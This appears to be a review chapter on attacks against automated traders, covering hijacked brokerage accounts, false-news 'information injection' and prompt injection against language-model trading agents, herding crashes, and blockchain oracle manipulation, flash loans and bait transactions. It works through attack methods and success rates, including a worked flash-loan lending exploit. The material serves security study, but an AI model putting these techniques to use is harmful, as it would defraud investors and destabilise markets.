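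The perturbation experiments described so far measure wrong forecasts, changed actions or the victim's losses, but none measures the attacker's profit.

### Profits from hijacked accounts

Criminals have carried out the last part of this chain with stolen brokerage accounts instead of deceived programs. In Japan in 2025, they logged in to customers' accounts, sold the shares there, and used the money to buy large amounts of particular stocks. They had apparently bought the same stocks for themselves earlier, and sold them as the price rose. *Securities Trading Accounts Compromised; Further Attacks Expected* reports that Japan's Financial Services Agency had counted 7,139 illegal transactions by June, with ¥571 billion in sales from the victims' accounts.

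That amount is the value of what the criminals sold, not their profit, which could be much smaller. The scheme gave them a way to profit without withdrawing money from the accounts. In April, the agency had not confirmed any fraudulent withdrawals, according to Jiji Press' *1,454 Stock Transactions via Hacked Accounts Found in Japan*.

The criminals tended to choose thinly traded stocks. This fits the calculation above, since the same purchase moves the price further when few people are trading. In one of these stocks, trading rose from tens of thousands of shares a day to 4.46 million on 26 March.

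Earlier cases used variations of the scheme. US prosecutors accused the day trader Joseph Willner of offering to sell shares at inflated prices while accomplices made hijacked accounts buy them, then buying the shares back at lower prices, usually within minutes, according to International Business Times' *Day trader indicted for 'cyber boiler room' scheme*. Yagemann and colleagues list 110 instances over two years, with revenue of $700,000. A Belgian investigation found software that had infected 20 victims and used their trading accounts to manipulate share prices for a profit of about €100,000. Dark Reading's *Stock Manipulation Botnet Surfaces* (2010) relied on a machine translation of a newspaper report for its account of the Belgian case, so the details are uncertain.

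Yagemann and colleagues studied whether criminals could automate such schemes. They simulated a network of infected computers that used hijacked accounts to place misleading orders while the criminal traded through a separate account. With about one hijacked account for every 67 ordinary traders, the criminal earned an average of 2.8 percent per attack in 2.5 seconds. The researchers estimate that four accounts would be enough for a stock such as IBM.

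They also claim that an attacker using 1,000 accounts could turn $100,000 into $1,022,000 in a year, with one attack per trading day. That would be a gain of 922 percent, but 252 attacks at 2.8 percent each would earn only 706 percent without reinvesting the profits. Both figures depend on a year of attacks going undetected and on real traders responding as the simulated ones did.

The researchers found that stolen accounts containing thousands of dollars were on sale for tens of dollars, and counted 1,005 Charles Schwab accounts sold on one criminal marketplace in three months.

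A criminal who hijacks a trading account chooses the stock, price and time of each trade, and doesn't need to know how any model works. The main disadvantages are that the owner can see the trades afterwards and that the account may hold little money. A deceived trading program might trade with a firm's much larger capital, and the firm might blame the losses on bad forecasting. Against an ordinary retail trader, though, hijacking looks like the easier way to make money.

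### Sabotage without a position

An attacker who only wants to harm the victim can skip the hardest parts of the chain. The program still has to make bad trades, but those trades don't have to move the price, and the attacker doesn't need to own any shares. For example, a competitor might want to ruin a rival's results, or an extortionist might want to show what will happen if the victim doesn't pay. The adversary in Ataiefard and Hemmati's paper lost money in every set-up, so it suits a saboteur better than a profit-seeker.

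In October 2026, intruders caused this kind of damage through GMO Internet, a Japanese company that rents out servers for automated currency trading. Customers used the servers to run MetaTrader programs around the clock, as ASCII.jp's *FX口座で不正操作の報告* explains. The company said the break-in might have affected 26,739 servers. The intruders apparently took the login details stored there and used them to trade through customers' brokerage accounts.

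One customer lost 4.3 million yen, almost everything in her account, when the attackers made about 50 trades in three minutes at around 5 a.m. (Jiji Press' *Forex Scam Victims Demand Answers after GMO Internet Attack*). According to Toyo Keizai's *GMO｢お名前.comデスクトップクラウド｣を襲ったサイバー攻撃*, customers' losses seemed to come from fees and repeated buying and selling at slightly worse prices. The attackers kept a running total of the money they had "destroyed", which reached 7.7 billion yen, but nobody seems to have verified that figure.

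The attackers tried to extort $50 million from GMO and, when it refused to pay, published what they said was customer data (The Straits Times' *Currency trading platform rocked by Japan hack and US$50m ransom*). GMO promised to compensate customers, and its chief executive admitted that the company had failed to act properly on an internal warning about the weakness (Mint's *Japanese online service company GMO apologizes for security breaches and promises compensation*).

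The press reports don't mention false market data. The intruders had the customers' passwords, so they didn't need to deceive the trading programs. But the same access might have let them copy the programs or alter the prices the programs received. Thousands of customers depended on this one company's security.

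## False news and posts fed to language-model traders

On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500 index dropped briefly, and *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that its companies lost $136 billion in value within three minutes.

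Nobody seems to know how much of the selling came from programs, and Wang and Saxena found no published estimate of how many automated readers took part. Researchers later showed that models that predict share prices from tweets are easy to mislead. In IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, the attacker only has to quote an influential person's post and change a word or two.

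### How a language-model agent trades

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly asks a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, what to do next, and then does it. In a trading agent, ordinary software collects prices and recent news and writes both into one block of text. It adds the agent's instructions, such as a rule to follow the trend, and sends everything to the model. Wang and Saxena write the decision as

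π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

where π is the agent, m is the market data (recent prices, trading volume and technical indicators) and x is the text. The action is to buy, sell or hold. The last two values are prices at which the agent will later close the trade to secure a gain or limit a loss.

The trading systems in earlier sections kept the prediction model separate from the execution logic. With a language-model trader, a single reply can contain both the forecast and the order. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined the published code of seven academic trading agents and found none that enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. These agents were research prototypes that couldn't place real orders, so someone who connects one to a brokerage account might add such limits.

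Language-model traders can be slow, so an attacker who posts false news doesn't need a fast connection. TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several agents share the work, took about four minutes per decision when Wang and Saxena timed it.

Brokers have begun to offer agent trading to ordinary customers. According to Wang and Saxena, Robinhood's 2026 Agentic Trading beta lets customers connect outside agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed. The other two offerings seem narrower, judging by the titles of the announcements Wang and Saxena cite. Interactive Brokers calls its product "controlled by the client", and Public.com's agents seem to be its own. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic accounts by September 2026, but that number doesn't show how many trade on news or how much money they hold.

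### An attacker who can only post

The attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* can only post text where the agent's news software will find it, for example on X, Reddit or an investor forum. The attacker doesn't know the agent's instructions or which model it uses, can't hack a news agency, and has no brokerage account or capital. Writing the post with a language model costs less than a cent. The post only has to look like news to go unnoticed.

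Wang and Saxena call this attack information injection, to distinguish it from prompt injection, where the attacker instructs the agent to ignore its rules and sell. Here the attacker feeds the agent a false report that something terrible has happened to the company, and the agent sells because its rules require it to act on news. A filter that searches for suspicious instructions won't catch the report, because it contains none.

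The distinction is less clear in the experiment because one of the five information techniques is partly a prompt injection. It presents a few selected indicators and instructs the agent to decide on those alone. Excluding this technique would slightly raise the average success rate for false information, so it doesn't explain the results below.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers placed each false item directly into the agent's input, so they did not test whether a posted item would reach it. In practice, news software may pass on only the top few headlines about each company, and a post from an unknown account may not be among them. The reported success rates therefore measure how often a false item changed a decision once it had reached the agent. When the researchers surrounded the false item with up to 240 other headlines, the agent's decision still changed every time. But those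 headlines were invented general market news, and none contradicted the false claim.

### About 10,000 decisions

The agent was about 130 lines of code around GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. It traded 15 US stocks, including Apple, Tesla and ExxonMobil, using daily price records. The researchers recorded its decision without an attack, then added one false item and counted the attack as a success if the action or the number of shares changed. When they repeated the unattacked decisions 150 times, none changed, so random variation in the model's replies doesn't explain the successes.

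The main comparison used 25 false-information templates and 20 prompt injections, each tried ten times on every stock.

| Content added to the agent's text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One false but concrete fact | 79% |
| A panel of fake technical indicators | 65% |
| The same claim from several supposed sources | 62% |
| A few selected indicators | 53% |
| A vague claim that opinion has shifted | 51% |
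| All false information | 62% |
| All prompt injections | 14% |

The test was unfavorable to the prompt injections. A quarter of them tried to misuse the agent's tools, but this agent had none. Excluding those injections raises their success rate to 16 percent. Most of the others were simple commands of a well-known type.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found no such gap. They attacked a team of agents running on GPT-4.1 models, using real prices and news for Bitcoin and four technology-related stocks from January to March 2026. The attacker altered a tenth of the articles or posts the team read. In cases where the team would have decided otherwise, false news articles produced the trade the attacker wanted 19 to 22 percent of the time, and instructions added to social-media posts did so 24 to 30 percent of the time. The difference was not statistically significant.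 The advantage of false news over prompt injection may therefore depend on the agent and the quality of the injections.

In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, two templates changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. Both were about 30 words long and reported a scandal involving a senior executive. They worked equally well with the company's ticker symbol added. Because the repetitions are almost identical, the researchers treat this as 15 successes out of 15, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. Even that calculation assumes the stocks are independent, although all the decisions came from the same trading day.

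Success depended more on the stock than on the technique, with averages ranging from 34 percent for Microsoft to 87 percent for Amazon. A post about one company rarely affected decisions about another (7 percent), so an attacker has to write a separate post for each target.

### Credibility cues

To find out what made the false reports convincing, Wang and Saxena edited them one phrase at a time. Removing either the apparent source or the urgent wording from a report that had always worked cut its success rate to 0. Adding a phrase that called the report unconfirmed cut the success rate by 60 to 80 percent. They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility and doesn't check the claim itself.

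The evidence for the fall to zero is much more limited than the evidence for the study's other results. It comes from one template on one stock, with five runs for each edit. Some of the edits also removed information as well as style. One phrase that the study counts as a source mentions a trading halt, which would matter to a trader.

In their earlier paper, by contrast, three newer models each sold in most cases after reading a one-line, unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company. Credibility cues probably help an attacker, but these results don't show that a false report needs them.

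### The trade the agent was already planning

Fake indicator panels changed 91 percent of decisions when the agent was about to hold, but only 12 percent when it was about to buy. The researchers explain that a fake panel can give the agent a reason to trade, but not a reason to reject a purchase that the real indicators support.

The scoring suggests a simpler explanation. The paper describes these panels as resembling signals to buy. If an agent was already going to buy and still buys after reading one, the attack counts as failed, even though the agent does what the panel recommends. The 12 percent figure therefore doesn't show that such an agent resists fake indicators. An attacker who wanted it to buy would get that result, and one who wanted to stop it from buying would use a different panel.

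The same effect probably explains why an invented earnings success changed 71 percent of decisions, while an invented disappointment changed only 22 percent. Most of the agents owned no shares and planned to hold, so bad news often gave them no reason to change that decision.

Agents that already owned shares never changed their decision, because even without an attack they always chose to sell, whether the position was making or losing money. Selling everything at the next opportunity is odd behavior for a model of a real investor. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether false news could frighten owners into selling, which is where it could do the most obvious damage.

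### What a changed decision is worth

Counting any changed decision as a success overstates how much control an attacker has. Wang and Saxena ran a second test, dated one trading day after the main one, with 22 kinds of invented event, each meant to cause either buying or selling. The agent's decision changed in 543 of 990 runs (55 percent), and changed to the intended action in 474 (48 percent). Most of the other changes were cancelled purchases, which still suited an attacker spreading bad news. Concrete events usually pushed the agent in the intended direction, while vague claims about market mood did so about half the time.

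The financial effect was small or unpredictable. Over two months of real prices for six stocks, a single false news item raised the final value of the victim's account, which had $10,000 of unborrowed money, by an average of $30 or $125, depending on the type of item.

A false item every day had more effect. False good news raised the value of the accounts by $1,309 on average, mostly because one of the stocks, Micron, happened to rise. False bad news lowered it by $309. The bad news made no difference to the Microsoft account, although the same kind of report had changed the agent's decision on Microsoft in every run of the main test. Perhaps the agent had no Microsoft shares to sell.

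Other studies also found that changed decisions don't reliably lead to losses. In the most successful attack by Na and colleagues, which required access to one agent's prompt, a typical changed decision altered the portfolio's final value by $0.

As with false prices, the attacker profits only by also trading. Each false item led the agent to trade about $16,000 of stock, using borrowed money as well as its own. Wang and Saxena estimate that someone trading ahead of those orders could make roughly $10 per deceived agent in a thinly traded stock. They didn't measure this, and the attacker they model couldn't make these trades because it has no capital. A more realistic attacker would need both a public account and a brokerage account, which is still far less access than falsifying a data feed requires.

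### Stronger and newer models

GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by current standards. The researchers justify using it by its speed and low cost, since news loses its value within minutes and a retail customer may run the agent on many stocks every day. They also tried five of their strongest attacks on the larger GPT-4o and on GPT-5, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering.

| Model | All five attacks | Two false-fact templates | Fake indicators |
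|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 43% | 60% |

Wang and Saxena conclude that a frontier reasoning model is no defence. The averages support this, but GPT-5 was much better at ignoring the false facts, the most dangerous type. It never acted on them for the two stocks it had no position in. The last column compares a single template on five stocks, so the difference between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o there is about one stock.

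In these tests, the researchers put the false item under a label that marked it as adversarial, which no real attacker would do and which probably made the models look safer. In a separate test on three stocks, they removed the label and moved the item to the top of the news. The attack's success rate rose from 0 to 46 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and from 34 to 60 percent against GPT-4o-mini. It hardly changed against GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where it was already about 70 percent. The researchers didn't repeat the GPT-5 test without the label, so the 45 percent measured for that model may be too low.

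*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* provides better evidence on recent models. It tested gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash. Each model saw the price for each of the last five minutes and managed 300 shares that it could keep or sell, a situation the larger study did not cover. After the false report of an SEC investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case and Luna sold in 77 percent of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

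Live prices didn't protect DeepSeek or Gemini. Both sold even when the price had risen 6 percent in five minutes, although a share that isn't falling is evidence against a disaster.

The researchers also showed the models four hoaxes that had moved real markets.

| Hoax | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold | Luna sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake press release about the company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
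| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | 99% | 96% | almost never |
| Fake tweet in the name of Eli Lilly, 2022 | 25% | 97% | 0% |
| False report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | 99% | 90% | almost never |

In nearly all its replies to the Associated Press and Pentagon items, Luna held its shares and wrote that the report needed confirmation. So a cheap model can be sceptical of at least some kinds of news.

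The Associated Press result for Gemini comes from a version that replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28 percent of cases, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. This seems to reflect training data about the event rather than an assessment of whether the claim was plausible. Testing with famous hoaxes can therefore make a model look safer than it would be against a new hoax.

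Neither paper tested the most capable models of 2026. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and most of the newer models they tested are small, fast versions.

Real news seems to affect agents much less than these fabrications do. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) compared agents that could read real headlines with agents that couldn't. Access to headlines changed how often agents sold stocks with bad news by only 1.3 percentage points, and the margin of error includes zero. Agents without headlines already sold these stocks more often than others, apparently because prices had reacted to the news. The two findings are compatible because most real bad news is mild and arrives alongside other information, while an attacker can invent a story as alarming as they like.

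### Attackers with more access

Other researchers gave their attackers more than a public account.

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) considers an attacker who can change the headlines about one company for one day, such as a dishonest editor or a hacker in a publisher's system. The target is an ordinary trading program that combines a price forecast with a language model's score for whether each headline is good or bad news. One attack replaces letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the program doesn't connect the headline with the company. The other adds a sentence that human readers can't see on the web page but the program still reads.

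FinBERT, a small language model for financial text, misjudged 99 percent of the headlines with replaced letters and 67 percent of those with hidden text. Attacks on a single day of a 14-month simulation reduced the trading program's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points, but the average loss was about 3.5 percent of its total return. The program stayed profitable, so its owner might never investigate. These attacks suit a news source that people also read, because a human editor would see nothing wrong. Wang and Saxena's false reports, by contrast, are visible to everyone, so anyone who knows the truth can expose them.

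*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker that rewrites real news with small changes to figures, causes or tone, and learns from the trading agent's reactions which kinds of change work best. The attacker can also alter the agent's instructions to encourage habits such as overconfidence. Over 60 days of Bitcoin trading in 2023, the attack changed 16 of the agent's decisions (26.67 percent). Without access to the instructions, it changed 14. The agent's return fell only from 23.5 to 22.3 percent. Three simpler attacks raised the return to between 40 and 53 percent, which is further evidence that the number of changed decisions is a poor measure of harm.

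Liu and colleagues also measured whether the agent's search software selected the false items, a step that Wang and Saxena skipped. On average, 69 percent of the items it retrieved were false. The attacker had added new false items every day, so that figure isn't the chance that a single post would be retrieved.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that tamper with components inside the operator's system. In a one-month simulation without trading fees, an agent that could choose its own tools earned 11.59 percent with real news, 7.81 percent with no news and 5.26 percent with false news. The false news therefore lowered its return by about 2.5 percentage points compared with having no news.

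A second agent, which followed fixed steps, returned 5.83 percent when fed false news. Yan and colleagues call this close to its normal performance, but its normal return was about 1 percent in their other experiments, so the effect of false news on this agent is unclear.

Tampering with the second agent's record of its own holdings did far more damage. The false record always showed that the agent owned shares, so the agent kept selling shares it didn't have and lost about 61 percent of its money as prices rose. The same type of attack raised the first agent's return from 7.81 to 9.83 percent, because that agent kept buying a stock that went up.

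| Study | Attacker's access | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Can post in public | Changed 62% of decisions |
| Na and colleagues | Can alter a tenth of the articles or posts | Got the wanted trade in 19–30% of eligible cases |
| Na and colleagues | Can alter one agent's prompt | Up to 99% of eligible cases |
| Liu and colleagues | Can add news, see the agent's reactions and alter its instructions | Changed 27% of decisions |
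| Rizvani and colleagues | Can alter one day's headlines about a company | Cut annual return by up to 17.7 points |
| Yan and colleagues | Can tamper inside the operator's system | Cut one agent's monthly return from 11.59% to 5.26% with false news |

The weakest attacker in the table has one of the highest success rates, mainly because the victims and the scoring differ. Wang and Saxena attacked a single small model and counted every change. Na and colleagues attacked a team of agents and counted only changes to the trade the attacker wanted. (How such a team is organised also affects how much false news gets through, which the section on defences covers.)

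### Many agents, one headline

If many agents follow the same source and use the same model and similar instructions, one false post may make them all sell within minutes, much as the twenty identical programs in the previous section all bought at once. Human traders tend to disagree about a story, so some buy while others sell. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding by trading agents, according to Wang and Saxena.

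To see how many agents it would take to cause a crash, the same researchers simulated a market for one stock priced at $100. Each agent managed 300 shares and responded to news the way one of the three recent models had in their tests. Other traders bought when the price fell below $100. On its own, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1 percent.

With 100 agents copying DeepSeek, the headline made the price fall by at least 5 percent in 2 percent of runs. That share rose to 92 percent with 200 agents and 100 percent with 300 or more. The results for the other two models were similar. In one run with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes.

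Together, those 400 agents held 120,000 shares, worth $12 million. When one trader sold the same number of shares over ten minutes, the price fell only 2.6 percent. The agents caused a larger drop because their orders all arrived within four minutes, faster than the other traders could absorb them.

An attacker could profit from a crash of this kind by selling short. Someone who borrowed 5,000 shares, sold them at $100 before posting the headline, and bought them back at $95 would make $25,000. The attacker would have to buy the shares back during the few minutes before the price recovered, but wouldn't need to control any of the agents.

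Four hundred agents are less than 0.3 percent of the agentic accounts that Robinhood reported. But each simulated agent has $30,000 in the same stock, and the researchers compare the simulated market to the market for a thinly traded company's stock. Real agents spread their money over many companies, and an average retail account may hold much less than $30,000. The crash also depends on every agent selling its whole position in one order.

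Agents react alike only in some cases. Agents using each of the three models sold after the Emulex press release, and 200 agents using any one model then crashed the market in 92 percent of runs. After the Associated Press tweet, 300 agents using DeepSeek or Gemini crashed the market in every run, while a market of Luna agents was unaffected. Agents using the same model can also react differently, depending on what they own and what they were about to do. The risk of herding therefore depends heavily on how many customers of the new brokerage services use the same model to trade the same stocks, and no public figures on this seem to exist.

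## Price manipulation and bait transactions on public blockchains

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep and check together. On Ethereum, one of the largest, anyone can publish a program that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Some of these programs run exchanges and others make loans. Outsiders can read the programs' code, their past trades and often their pending orders, so an attacker has to guess much less than in an ordinary market.

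### Public orders and all-or-nothing transactions

Most stock exchanges keep an order private until they have processed it. An Ethereum transaction usually waits first in a public queue, the mempool. A computer called a validator then adds it to the record as part of a block, and a new block arrives about every 12 seconds. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* describes trading programs that search the queue for large purchases and act on them before they happen. An attacker can therefore show such a program an order that may never take place. (Traders can avoid the queue by sending orders privately to the companies that assemble blocks.)

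A single blockchain transaction can contain several steps, such as borrowing, buying and selling. If one step fails, the network cancels all of them and the sender loses only a processing fee. Nobody else can trade between the steps. A spoofer on an ordinary exchange risks having their fake orders filled, but an attacker on a blockchain can write the transaction so that it fails unless it makes a profit.

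### How one trade changes a pool's price

Many blockchain exchanges have no order book. They hold a pool of two assets, and anyone can add one and take out the other. In a constant-product pool, the amounts must satisfy

x × y = k

where x and y are the amounts of the two assets and k stays the same when people trade, ignoring fees. The price of the first asset is y ÷ x.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) and 2,000,000 USDC, a token designed to be worth one dollar. The product of the two amounts, k, is 2 billion, and ETH costs $2,000. If a trader adds 1,000,000 USDC, the pool has 3,000,000 USDC and must hold 666.67 ETH to keep k constant, so the trader receives 333.33 ETH.

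| | ETH in the pool | USDC in the pool | Price of ETH |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | $2,000 |
| After the trader adds 1,000,000 USDC | 666.67 | 3,000,000 | $4,500 |
| After the trader returns the 333.33 ETH | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | $2,000 |

The trader paid an average of $3,000 per ETH, which would be a bad deal for someone keeping it, but selling the ETH back to the pool returns the whole 1,000,000 USDC before fees. If both trades are in one transaction, nobody else can sell to the pool at the high price in between, so the trader more than doubles the price and pays only fees. With an exchange fee of 0.3 percent per trade, the round trip costs about $4,000.

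The trader can borrow the $1 million through a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within one transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the transaction fails and the loan never happens, so the lender needs no collateral and has no reason to check who is borrowing. A fee of 0.05 percent would add $500 to the trader's costs in this example.

### Programs that lend on a price

A false price benefits the attacker only if another program acts on it before the attacker reverses the purchase. Programs on a blockchain can't look up prices elsewhere by themselves, so they rely on a price oracle, a service or contract that supplies a price. The simplest kind reads the current price in a pool like the one above.

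Suppose a lending program uses that oracle and lends up to 75 percent of the value of a borrower's collateral. The attacker deposits 200 ETH, worth $400,000 at the true price. The program values them at $4,500 each, or $900,000 in total, and lends $675,000. The attacker reverses the purchase, abandons the 200 ETH and keeps the loan, for a profit of about $270,000 after fees. A larger flash loan could pay for the collateral too.

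The lending program multiplies a price by a quantity and pays out, without forecasting anything, so the attacker doesn't have to find a weakness in a neural network or keep the change small. A price wrong by 125 percent works better than one wrong by 0.025 percent, unless the program rejects sudden jumps. The attacker also receives the money directly from the victim, whereas someone who deceives a trading program profits only if they trade too.

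Lending programs also liquidate loans by selling a borrower's collateral when its value falls too low. An attacker can push the oracle's price down to trigger these sales and buy the collateral at a discount. Here the program does trade, but it responds to a fixed threshold rather than a forecast. Losses from lending and liquidation therefore show that relying on one price source is dangerous, but they are weak evidence about whether anyone could fool a prediction model.

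### Averaging the price over time

An oracle can make the attack harder by reporting a time-weighted average,

average price = sum of (each price × the time it lasted) ÷ total time

A price that rises and falls back within one transaction lasts no time, so it doesn't affect a time-weighted average. To change the average, the attacker has to keep the false price in place until at least the next block, and a flash loan can't last that long.

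Other traders can then profit from the false price. In the example, they would buy ETH elsewhere for $2,000 and sell it to the pool until the pool's price returned to $2,000. The attacker would have paid $1,000,000 for 333.33 ETH worth $666,667, which raises the cost of the attack from about $4,000 to $333,333. The attack would also barely move a 30-minute average, which rises only from $2,000 to about $2,017 if the false price of $4,500 lasts 12 seconds.

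To raise that average to $4,500 within 12 seconds, the attacker would have to push the pool's price to $377,000. This would take about $25 million, most of which other traders would then collect.

An attacker who controls the validator for two blocks in a row can avoid much of this loss by raising the price at the end of the first block and reversing the trade at the start of the second, before anyone else can sell to the pool. The raised price lasts for 12 seconds, so it still counts towards the average, but the attacker again pays mainly fees. The attacker needs its own capital or an ordinary loan to do this.

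Averages also react slowly to real price changes. If ETH drops by a third in five minutes, a 30-minute average stays well above the market price, and borrowers can take out loans that their collateral no longer covers. A longer window makes the average harder to manipulate but leaves it out of date for longer.

### Mango Markets, October 2022

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg withdrew about $110 million of other people's cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, a lending and trading system on the Solana blockchain. He did this by raising the price of MNGO, Mango's own token, which few people traded.

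Eisenberg opened two accounts with about $5 million in each. He used one to sell the other a large number of perpetuals, contracts with no expiry date whose value follows the price of a token. He then bought MNGO on outside exchanges whose prices fed Mango's oracle. American authorities said MNGO's price rose more than tenfold in less than an hour.

Eisenberg owned both sides of the contract, so the gain in one account should have cancelled the loss in the other. But Mango let the winning account borrow against its paper profit, while the losing account could lose no more than its deposit. When the price fell, the lenders were left with nearly worthless collateral.

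The oracle reported real prices from real trades, so checking its messages for tampering would have found nothing wrong. Eisenberg paid to keep the price up for minutes and didn't need a flash loan or an instant reversal. Averaging the price over a short period would therefore probably have raised his costs without stopping him.

A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (fraud carried out by electronic communication). Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three verdicts in May 2025. The judge vacated the two commodities convictions, which left prosecutors free to consider new charges, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud.

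One of the judge's reasons was that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that they tied it to New York through a contractor's staff in Manhattan, who helped identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie who tried to withdraw his tokens. Neither was an essential part of the alleged crimes.

The other reason applied to wire fraud and matters more for automated systems. Subramanian found that Eisenberg had not lied, because Mango's program measured the value of his collateral itself and had no terms requiring him to repay. Prosecutors appealed. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argued in their brief of 22 December 2025 that the word "borrow" implies repayment, that Mango's user guide said so too, and that its program was no different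 from the software banks use to approve loans. No decision on the appeal seems to have been reported by mid-November 2026.

The ruling doesn't establish that oracle manipulation is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge assessed the MNGO trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. Mango's code allowed the loan, but that was no defence to those trades.

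### The bait transactions of April 2023

In a sandwich attack, an automated trading program detects someone's large pending purchase in the public queue, buys first, and sells immediately after that purchase pushes the price higher.

Suppose a trader is about to spend 200,000 USDC on ETH in the pool above. A bot that spends 100,000 USDC on ETH just before the trade and sells the ETH just after makes about $19,400, ignoring fees. The trader receives 82.8 ETH instead of 90.9. This is a form of maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. Fortune (2024) noted that many people in the industry find MEV distasteful but that it isn't illegal.

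The bot can't put its two trades and the other person's purchase in a single transaction, because it can't sign for the other person. It has to send them as a bundle, asking for all three to go into the block in that order or not at all. Ethereum's rules don't enforce this request, so the bot depends on the validator publishing the block unchanged.

Most validators use MEV-Boost, software that lets specialist companies assemble their blocks. An intermediary called a relay hides a block's contents until the validator has signed a commitment to publish it. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno found a way to see the contents without being bound by the commitment.

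They had set up more than a dozen validators, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. Shortly before one validator's turn to add a block, they placed eight bait transactions in the public queue. These looked like large purchases of thinly traded tokens, so the bots arranged to buy the same tokens first.

UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026), citing CoinDesk's reporting, describes the rest of the scheme. The brothers' validator signed a block header with two fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. The relay didn't check those fields and released the block's contents. The brothers then built their own block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens. The bots' purchases pushed up the tokens' prices, and the brothers sold to them at those higher prices.

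In about 12 seconds, the bots lost around $25 million and were left holding nearly worthless tokens. The network fined the brothers' validator about 1 ether, then worth less than $2,000. According to BTC-ECHO, the network also excluded the validator for signing two blocks in the same slot.

This case is a rare real example of someone designing market data to make particular trading programs place bad orders. But the bait alone would not have been enough. If the relay had checked the header, the brothers could not have swapped the transactions, and the bots might have profited at their expense. The case is therefore better evidence that bots will act on a planted order than that someone can profit by placing orders alone.

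The brothers also needed more money than an ordinary trader. Each Ethereum validator requires a deposit of 32 ether, so running more than a dozen would have tied up over $700,000 at April 2023 prices, although they could recover most of it. They needed tokens to sell as well.

The victims' behavior was probably easier to study than it would have been on a stock exchange, because a blockchain records every completed trade with the address that made it. An outsider can follow one bot for months without knowing who owns it. Prosecutors said the brothers had studied the bots' trading strategies, according to NDTV's *US Judge Declares Mistrial In MIT Grad Brothers' $25 Million Crypto Fraud*.

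### The acquittal of November 2026

American prosecutors charged the brothers in 2024 with crimes including wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. After a three-week trial, the jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025. A juror told reporters that the jury had agreed about what happened but struggled to apply the law to it.

Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the recipient's decision, and she found none. Someone who places a transaction in the public queue doesn't promise that it will end up in a block. The zeros in the block header were false, but the relay never checked them, so they didn't affect what it did.

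Prosecutors had argued that nearly every step was meant to trick the bots. They also pointed out that MEV-Boost was designed, according to its specifications, to stop validators from changing blocks, and that its developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours. Clarke accepted that the scheme may have "frustrated the spirit" of that design. But Protos' *Code is Law* reports that she described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She ruled only on the charges, not on whether the brothers had acted morally or broken other laws.

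The acquittal is probably final. American prosecutors generally can't appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has failed to agree, because a successful appeal would mean a second trial. They could appeal in the Mango case because that jury had convicted, so a higher court could restore the verdict without a new trial.

Both judges relied on the fact that there were no terms of use and none of the protections that regulated markets have. Their reasoning would be much less useful to someone who deceived a program on a stock exchange, where rules against manipulation cover the orders themselves.

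### How much oracle manipulation costs

Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, estimated that attackers took $403.2 million in 41 oracle manipulations in 2022. For 2024, OWASP, a software security non-profit, put the total at only $8.8 million in its list of common flaws. The two organisations use different definitions, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the problem has almost disappeared.

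OWASP's list has a separate entry for flash-loan attacks, with losses of $33.8 million. Attackers often use flash loans to fund oracle manipulation, so some of those losses could belong in either category. In April 2025, an attacker took about $7 million from KiloEx, a blockchain exchange, because a missing permission check let the attacker set prices directly. That theft could likewise be counted as oracle manipulation or as an access-control failure.

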